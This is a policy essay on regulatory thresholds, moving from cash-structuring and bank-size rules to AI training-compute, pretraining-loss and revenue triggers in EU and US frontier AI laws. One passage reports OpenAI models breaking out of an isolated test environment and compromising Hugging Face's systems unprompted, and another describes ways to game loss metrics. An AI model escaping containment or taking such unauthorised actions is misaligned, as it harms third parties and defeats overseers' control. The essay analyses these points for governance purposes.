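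The ruling badly hurt prosecutors because agents had rarely gathered evidence that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. The Justice Department had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted petitioned the courts, according to *Structuring*, a section of the department's manual for prosecutors. Congress removed the word "willfully" for this offence in September 1994. Since then the government has had to prove that the defendant structured cash, knew of the bank's duty to report, and meant to evade the report, but not that the money came from crime. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a conviction that rested on two transactions in one day.

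### Suspicious-activity reports and the seizures

The offence can be enforced only if somebody notices the pattern. Banks must also file suspicious-activity reports on conduct that might point to money laundering, tax evasion or other crime. A bank that sees $9,500 arrive on eight days out of ten can therefore alert the government even though it never has to file a currency transaction report. The suspicious-activity rule has no fixed counting period and relies on the bank's judgement, so a customer can't plan around it as precisely.

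The law against structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid bank reports, caught many people whom Congress did not have in mind. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money by civil process, mainly for structuring. Teams of investigators had picked cases from bank reports. The auditors could tell where the money came from in 278 cases, and in 252 of them, or 91 percent, they found no sign of an illegal source or other illegal activity. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

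Most of the owners ran shops, restaurants, petrol stations and other cash businesses, much like Ginsburg's careful shopkeeper. Agents usually seized the money based on the pattern of deposits alone and asked the owner about it afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner offered a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it.

The sample does not show that 91 percent of all structurers are honest. A drug dealer who also faces laundering charges may not appear among civil seizures based mainly on structuring, and a skilled one may never come to a bank's attention. The sample shows whose money investigators seize when they go by the deposit pattern and treat purpose as an afterthought, since a launderer's deposits can look the same as a grocer's. The IRS stopped pursuing lawful money in October 2014, except in special circumstances, and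 civil structuring investigations with seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. Starting in June 2016, it sent about 1,861 letters to owners who might be able to reclaim property. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the agency's head of criminal investigation replied to the audit that the division had never broken the law, which makes no distinction between legal and illegal sources.

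A longer counting period would make it harder to split deposits, without requiring any inquiry into the depositor's purpose. With a weekly total, the person with $25,000 would need three weeks instead of three days to avoid a report. But a shop that banks $2,500 on each of five days would reach $12,500, and its bank would file a report every week. Under the separate rule for trades and businesses in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a dealer who receives cash in instalments must add to the first payment any others that arrive within a year of it for the same sale or related sales. This works better because the sale links the instalments, while bank deposits have no such link to each other.

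### The threshold in late 2026

The threshold was $10,000 when the Haymarket customer bought his cheques in 1980 and it still is, so inflation has steadily brought sums of lower real value within the rule. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. A new customer can't get around a test of relationship length by splitting up cash, or meet it any sooner, though a launderer could still recruit an old customer.

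At the Mexican border the government has instead lowered the reporting line. FinCEN requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Splitting transactions to stay under this line is risky too, because the offence in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also covers reports that the Treasury demands by special order.

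### Bank asset lines

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 attached duties to bank size. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets had to run annual stress tests, set up a risk committee and answer to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the Durbin Amendment capped the debit card fees they could charge shops. Banks with more than $50 billion also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to produce a yearly plan for how they would be wound up. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists other thresholds at $500 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion. Most of them use asset size, though regulators also compute systemic-importance scores for the largest banks from several measures.

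*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates the cost of the rules from how banks reacted to them. It uses the quarterly accounts of American banks with at least $1 billion of assets from 2001 to 2019, and measures size by each group's consolidated assets, as the Dodd–Frank Act does. The number of banks with $10–11 billion of assets for every bank with $9–10 billion fell from 1.09 before the Act to 0.42 after it. Banks did not cluster just below $20 billion or $40 billion, round numbers that trigger no duties, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the change.

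Their model turns this excess into money. A bank's profit is nearly flat around its best size, so a small cut costs it little. If a bank's best size is *S* and it shrinks to a threshold *T*, the model puts the share of profit lost at

1 − (1 + *d*) × e^(−*d*), where *d* = ln(*S*/*T*).

Shrinking from $11 billion to $10 billion costs a bank about 0.4 percent of profit, while shrinking from $15 billion costs about 6.3 percent. If the largest bank that chooses to shrink would otherwise have had $11 billion, the rules must cost it about 0.4 percent of profit. The paper's estimate is 0.41 percent at the $10 billion line and a further 0.11 percent at $50 billion, where the largest bank that shrinks would have had about $52 billion. The rules therefore cost a $50 billion bank about $4.2 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

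Banks had claimed far higher costs, 9.9 percent of profit in one survey and 1.8 percent in another, and the paper suggests they may have exaggerated for the sake of lobbying. But the paper's own estimate could be too low, because it assumes that every bank that would gain from shrinking does so. Most of the Pakistani taxpayers in Kleven and Waseem's data failed to take an obvious gain. Banks are better advised than those taxpayers, and leaving out the first years after 2010 hardly changed the estimate, so the understatement is probably much smaller for banks.

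Staying below a line also affects borrowers. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just under the lines grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on loans. Banks were staying below size lines before Dodd–Frank, too. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes banks that bunched below $250 million, the line above which they faced more demanding tests of their lending to local communities.

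Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti found in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Because the threshold is a notch, a bank that plans to cross it does better to end up well above it. A threshold meant to spare smaller banks can therefore lead some of them to merge.

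The measuring period matters here as much as it does for cash. Among the $10 billion duties, the stress test used the average of four quarters, the card-fee cap used assets at the end of the calendar year, and the consumer bureau used the lowest of four consecutive quarters. A bank that ends the four quarters of a year with $9.8, $10.4, $10.5 and $9.9 billion has an average of $10.15 billion, so it must run the stress test but is not subject to the fee cap or the consumer bureau. The year-end figure is the easiest to manage, because the bank has to be below $10 billion on only one day.

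In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules and freed most banks below $250 billion from having to run the stress tests. Using one year of data after the change, Alvero and colleagues estimate that the cost of crossing $10 billion fell by about half and the cost of crossing $50 billion almost vanished. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, which they attribute to duties that still applied there, such as the fee cap. In 2019 regulators replaced the single class above $50 billion with four, each adding a few duties. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary covering 2016 to 2023, finds that bunching fell under the new framework. This agrees with the Pakistani evidence that gradual schedules produce less bunching, but the duties also became lighter for many banks, which alone would have weakened the motive to bunch.

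A bank can't get below the size line by splitting itself up, as people split cash, because the assets of the whole group are counted together. But the count covers only what the group owns. ICLE, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, argues that the fee cap encouraged financial technology firms to build card businesses with partner banks below $10 billion. The card business can then grow very large while the bank that issues the cards stays small, because the customers belong to a firm outside the group.

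## One number: training compute

A developer that keeps a model below a compute threshold has to accept a weaker model, much as a bank that keeps its assets below $10 billion has to stay smaller than it would like. But accountants settled long ago what counts as a bank's assets, while AI developers and regulators still disagree about what counts as a model's training compute. Two developers can build equally capable models in different ways and report very different compute totals.

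The EU has the most detailed rules for counting training compute. American laws have generally set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and some add a revenue test.

### The EU test

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

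A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model passes the threshold or the day it learns that the model will. Under the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, providers should estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, so the duty can arise before the model exists. A provider that contests the presumption has to show that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission rejects poorly supported arguments.

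The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the data set, the compute or a stand-in such as cost or energy, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

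A developer that stops at 0.9 × 10^25 operations therefore avoids the presumption but is still covered by the Act. It also can't work out the cheapest way to avoid designation, because the Commission weighs the seven criteria without requiring a model to meet a fixed number of them. The drawback is that the Commission has to find the model, collect the evidence and defend its decision, none of which it needs to do when a provider reports a figure above 10^25. If the threshold goes out of date, the Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without a new statute.

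### Which operations belong in the total

The Act's recitals count computation spent on activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. President Biden's executive order left out synthetic data, so two rules with the same 10^26 threshold can cover different models.

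The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. A provider can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. A provider can also start from the model's design. For an ordinary dense model, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations.

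The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Whether a model this close to the threshold counts as crossing it depends on how the provider estimates compute.

Many firms adapt a model that somebody else trained. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. If the firm can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 when the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A model that passed the compute threshold took more than 10^25 operations, so the substitute is always lower than the true limit and a firm gains nothing by not asking for the figure.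 Two sister companies could stay under the limit by each adding 30 percent in turn, unless the Commission counted their work together.

### What the total can leave out

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, explained in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff that the computation behind a student comes from training it, running the teacher to produce the outputs, and training the teacher. Policies usually count only the student's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Meta distilled the mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

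Distillation would be hard to catch with a purpose test because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, so a developer always has an ordinary commercial reason to make one. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on compute thresholds, describes distillation as a way to produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the training operations.

A counting rule could add some or all of the teacher's compute to the student's. If the teacher took 3 × 10^25 operations and the rule adds all of them, every student is above the EU threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. The rule could instead divide the teacher's compute among its students. With 20 students, each would be assigned 1.5 × 10^24 operations, but the developer could halve that by making 20 more. A narrower rule would add only the compute used to run the teacher when generating the student's training material. The developer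 can measure that amount and assign it to a single student. It leaves out most of the teacher's contribution, though, so a law that uses this rule also needs designation or capability tests.

The EU counts the computation that generates synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pre-training compute. However, phi-4's data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a developer that buys text from another company may not know how many operations went into it. It is also unclear where synthetic data generation begins and ends. Kimi K2's developers used models to write practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes, and other developers use models to filter data or add reasoning steps to simple problems. Epoch AI doubts that existing rules capture all of this.

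Epoch AI also treats the computation used for reward models as missing from the regulatory count. These separate models score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and developers may generate millions of answers to train them. One could argue that the EU recitals do include this computation, since a reward model exists to improve another model's capabilities and the recitals' list of examples is not exhaustive. The Commission's science service, the JRC, uses such auxiliary models as a case study in its report on compute, along with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating those games took far more computation than learning from them, so counting only the learning steps would have left out most of the computation.

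A developer can also start from an existing model, for example by taking one that required 8 × 10^24 operations and training it with another 4 × 10^24. The new training alone is well under the EU threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over it. A rule with California's wording counts the total, because it includes the original run. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, infers that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably both continuing to pre-train existing models. If so, a rule that reset the count with each release would leave out much of the compute used to train their models.

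The operations counted in training compute also vary in precision, and less precise ones run faster. Nesov notes that Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is 4.4 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, while older chips were about twice as fast. An hour on the same chip can therefore add very different amounts to the total, depending on the format. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would remove most of that difference.

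No definition of training compute can include what happens after release, when a model can work longer on each question and a product can give it a web browser or a place to run code. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much stronger programmer through tools and integration, with no additional training. Capturing these gains requires testing the finished system, with its tools and at the longest thinking time users can buy.

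### The same project above and below the threshold

Suppose a developer in the EU distils a model from a larger one of its own. The figures are invented, except that generating the synthetic data takes a quarter as much compute as pre-training, as it did for phi-4. The threshold is 10 in the table's units.

| Work | Operations (× 10^24) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6.0 | 6.0 |
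| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Training and running reward models | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Running the teacher for the student to imitate | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| Training the teacher | 30.0 | 40.5 |

Pre-training and post-training, the two activities the Biden order counted, add up to 7.5. Counting the three activities named in the EU recitals brings the total to 9.0, still below the EU threshold. But the recitals cover activities meant to improve the model's capabilities, and running a reward model or a teacher fits that description. On this reading, the total is 10.5 and the presumption applies.

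The developer could also buy the synthetic data from an outside company and leave that company's computation out of its total. The broad reading would then give 9.0 instead of 10.5 for an identical model. A rule can close this gap by counting computation done on the developer's behalf, just as the cash rules combine deposits made on behalf of one person.

### How far compute has drifted from capability

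When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and increasing pre-training compute reliably produced a more capable model. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question. Reinforcement learning also raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, using a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

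On these figures, a developer could stay under a 10^25 threshold with little loss of ability. A developer planning 10^25 operations of pre-training and 10^24 of reinforcement learning could cut the pre-training to 8.9 × 10^24, keep all the reinforcement learning and finish at 9.9 × 10^24. The model would lose a little general ability and keep nearly all the gain from reinforcement learning. A flat sum counts operations in both stages equally, though reinforcement learning currently yields much more per operation. Lawmakers could give it a higher weight, but nobody has measured the right one, and it would change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

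Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 operations. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't explain the low number. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26. He still thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, which is consistent with Anthropic's wording of "most". Outsiders who study these models closely can evidently be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to check a filing.

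The disclosure undermines the American threshold more than the European one. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models. He also expects it to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The advice goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it more credible.

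According to the same report, McCandlish said that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms the break-in and adds that nobody had told the models to target the company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply.

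The compute threshold explains this only if the models involved were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and developers usually keep such figures secret. Lowering the threshold would not help if the obstacle was the law's definition of a reportable incident. California may reduce its dependence on the threshold anyway. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a recommendation that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

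As spending grows, more models pass each compute threshold every year than the year before. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. A regulator worried about its workload would want to raise the threshold. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 15 months.

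Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a load that a regulator could plan for. But a developer would have to know its rivals' largest run to tell whether the law applied to it, so the regulator would need to collect and publish that figure. A moving threshold also exempts a model as soon as somebody else trains a much bigger one, even if the first model is as dangerous as before.

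### Pretraining loss as a rival metric

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number, pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model does this. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms. A lower loss is better, so a trigger based on loss would cover models below a threshold.

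Loss reflects the progress that compute misses, because a developer with better algorithms reaches a lower loss with the same number of operations. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published losses, excluding that of its internal model. Loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

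Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. He proposes this to pace development, but the metric could serve equally well in a scope trigger. Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 200, a model that splits it into 130 tokens has a loss of 1.54 per token, and one that splits it into 200 tokens has a loss of 1.0. Measuring loss per character would fix that, but developers would also have to use the same test text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own code.

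Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures, which compare models' loss with their overall capability scores. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

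Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse, for instance by adjusting the training, without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^−100, its average loss rises by about 0.1. On the scale of OpenAI's figures, that would hide more than seven months of recent progress, and users would hardly notice the difference. Capping how much any single token can add to the average would prevent this, though perhaps not subtler methods.

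His remaining objection is that a limit covering only pre-training would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) discusses another of Anthropic's points, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

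Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would do some good and could be part of a larger scheme. Developers could avoid a loss criterion in a scope trigger with almost no effort, so joining it to a compute threshold with "and" would weaken the rule. Joining it with "or" would bring in some efficient models whose developers report honestly. Kaplan lists three additions to loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much the model speeds up AI research.

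### Why compute is still hard to escape

A developer can easily make a model's loss figure worse on purpose, but if it counts all its compute honestly, it can lower the total only by computing less. Better algorithms don't change this as much as they seem to. A developer that can match last year's model with a sixth of the operations can also use the full amount to train a much better one. If it stays below the threshold, it falls behind competitors that use similar methods and more compute, and this disadvantage remains large however efficient everyone becomes. But compute becomes a weaker indicator of danger as efficiency improves, since a model just below the threshold next year may be more capable than the models the legislature meant to cover.

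Compute can still be estimated early and checked by outsiders, which is why lawmakers chose it, and it means much the same at every company. Epoch AI lists the ways compute can mislead but still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear among the models trained with the most compute. It suggests using compute to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, but doesn't expect it to predict how capable each one is.

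Heim and Koessler made much the same case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), before most of the recent drift. They argued that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and closer study, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and that the developer's duties should depend on the results. They also expected regulators to update the number and add other metrics. The EU test largely follows this pattern in its notification and rebuttal rules, but the heavier duties begin with the presumption, before anyone has studied the model. An error in the count therefore matters more than it would if passing the threshold only opened an inquiry.

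California's law requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that rest on compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first criterion, but the Anthropic disclosure suggests that it does badly on the last unless someone besides the developer can see the records.

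## All-of triggers in frontier AI laws

American lawmakers seldom use compute alone to decide which AI developers have the heaviest duties. Most add a financial test, usually revenue, so that a small firm that trains one very large model does not face the same requirements as a company with billions in sales. The duties apply only to developers that meet every test, so each added test gives firms another way to avoid them.

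In the formulas below, *C* is the most compute a developer has used to train one model, *R* is its revenue and *S* is its spending on AI development. California's law and the federal bills add affiliates' revenue or spending to the developer's own.

### Compute and revenue in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works in two steps. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has light duties, chiefly publishing a report with each new model and reporting serious incidents. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one, which must also publish and follow a safety framework, when

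*C* > 10^26 and *R* > $500 million,

where *R* is gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. It includes the revenue of affiliates, even those under indirect control, according to the definition that the legal database CounselStack reproduces. The all-of trigger therefore guards only the heavier duties. A laboratory with a model of 3 × 10^26 operations and no sales still has the light ones.

New York and Illinois have the same test. In 2026 New York repealed the operative article of its new AI law and replaced it, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

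### Bills that also count spending

The main federal bill, H.R. 9925, keeps California's compute threshold and changes the money test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is "large" when

*C* > 10^26, *R* > $50 million and *S* ≥ $1 billion,

with both sums taken over the preceding 36 months. That averages out at less than $17 million of revenue and about $333 million of spending a year. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The same formula with *R* > $5 billion and *S* ≥ $10 billion defines a "very large" developer, whose safeguards a licensed verification body would also have to assess.

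The bill's definition of spending includes money for development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the firm records it as a running cost or an asset. A firm therefore can't reduce *S* by changing its bookkeeping.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress had not passed it by December.

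Anthropic proposed a nested trigger in June 2026. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would cover developers for which

*C* > 10^25 and (*R* > $500 million or *S* > $1 billion),

where *R* is yearly revenue derived from AI, *S* is yearly spending on AI research and development, and the revenue figure rises with inflation. The Massachusetts Senate adopted a trigger of the same form, with revenue and research spending as alternatives. A House proposal in the same state, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, spelled out the money test as more than $500 million of AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion of AI research spending in the preceding calendar year.

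Massachusetts would attach heavier duties to its trigger than the other states do. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Senate amendment, would require a risk report every 180 days, a yearly audit and an outside evaluation of the developer's models at least every 120 days. Anthropic supports the Senate text. OpenAI asked instead for a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

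The Massachusetts text may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is part of an economic development bill. The Senate passed that bill on 24 July, but the House version has no AI provisions, and a committee of both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July. If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

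| Law or proposal | Condition for the heavier duties | Period for the money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | *C* > 10^26 and *R* > $500 million | Preceding calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | *C* > 10^26, *R* > $50 million and *S* ≥ $1 billion | Preceding 36 months, tested monthly | Introduced, not passed |
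| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | *C* > 10^26, *R* > $5 billion and *S* ≥ $10 billion | The same | The same |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Frontier developer, and (AI revenue or AI research spending above its limit) | Preceding calendar year | In negotiation until 5 January |
| Anthropic's framework | *C* > 10^25 and (AI revenue > $500 million or AI research spending > $1 billion) | One year | Proposal |

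### How the money test changed

The first prominent American bill with an all-of trigger was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1909*, filed in January 2025, has the same form. It prices the compute at the average market rate for cloud computing when training starts, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company with its own data centre could not argue that its chips cost it less than the market rate.

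As computing gets cheaper, it takes more compute to reach a cost floor. The chips in the previous section's example perform 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40 percent of their peak speed, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs $139 million, which is above the $100 million floor, so the compute threshold decides whether the law applies. At $1 an hour it costs only $69 million, and a developer stays outside the law until it reaches 1.44 × 10^26 operations. The effective threshold has then risen by 44 percent without any change to the law, while better algorithms are making each operation more productive.

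New York began with a cost test too. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-A* defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million in compute and had spent more than $100 million in total training such models. It exempted accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The $5 million test added little, because a developer could spend $100 million without any one model passing $5 million only by training at least twenty models.

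The early version of the RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, which it defined as any supervised technique that uses a larger model, or that model's output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A firm that distilled another company's model would still have remained outside the bill until its own spending passed $100 million. The clause would mostly have added smaller models that a compute threshold misses, made by companies the bill already covered.

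New York's March 2026 amendments replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The change gave developers a single test across the states but removed the only state rule that dealt with distillation by name. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes a wider pattern in state bills up to June 2026, in which the strictest versions failed and those close to what companies already did became law.

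The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* used the same thresholds as SB 1047 but required a model to meet only one of them. It defined a frontier model as one with more than 10^26 operations *or* a compute cost above $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a model crosses the cost threshold at 0.72 × 10^26 operations, so the bill would cover models that SB 1047 left out.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which added two revenue tiers to the 10^26 threshold. To count as a frontier developer, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, and to count as a large one it needed more than $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). The lower tier was new. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*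 (2026), the states use revenue only to decide which developers are large, so the draft would have exempted a developer with little revenue even from reporting incidents.

Seven weeks later the same sponsors turned this part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. They moved the $50 million revenue floor from the basic definition to the "large" one, alongside the spending test, which left the basic definition with no revenue test. In the June draft, a laboratory with $40 million of yearly revenue and $2 billion of yearly spending had no duties as a frontier developer. Under the July bill it has all the duties of a large one, because its revenue over 36 months, $120 million, exceeds the floor.

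Anthropic's position also changed. In July 2025 it proposed covering companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). By June 2026 it had raised the revenue figure fivefold and dropped capital spending. A company that builds data centres for others would no longer risk qualifying through its construction spending, although the compute criterion would probably have excluded it anyway.

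### Who falls outside

A developer with $5 billion from investors, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and no product on sale would be a frontier developer in California, but not a large one, no matter how much it spent. It would not be large under the FRONTIER Act either, because it would fail the $50 million revenue test. Only the nested form used by Anthropic and the Massachusetts Senate would cover it, because that form can count spending in place of revenue.

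This gap matters because such a developer can do dangerous work without selling anything. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. But a company that keeps its best model in-house to speed up its own research may earn too little from it to need a framework. A developer near the federal revenue threshold can also avoid crossing it cheaply. A laboratory on course to earn $60 million over three years could forgo $10 million and avoid the heavier tier, a small sum next to $1 billion of spending. A laboratory with established customers cannot do this, and $500 million is much harder to forgo than $10 million.

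SB 53 and the federal bill also leave out different firms. A large retailer that trains one model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations immediately becomes a large frontier developer in California, because the state counts all its sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would not count as large unless it also spent $1 billion on AI development in 36 months. A test of AI-derived revenue would require the retailer to work out how much of its sales came from AI, which ordinary accounts do not show.

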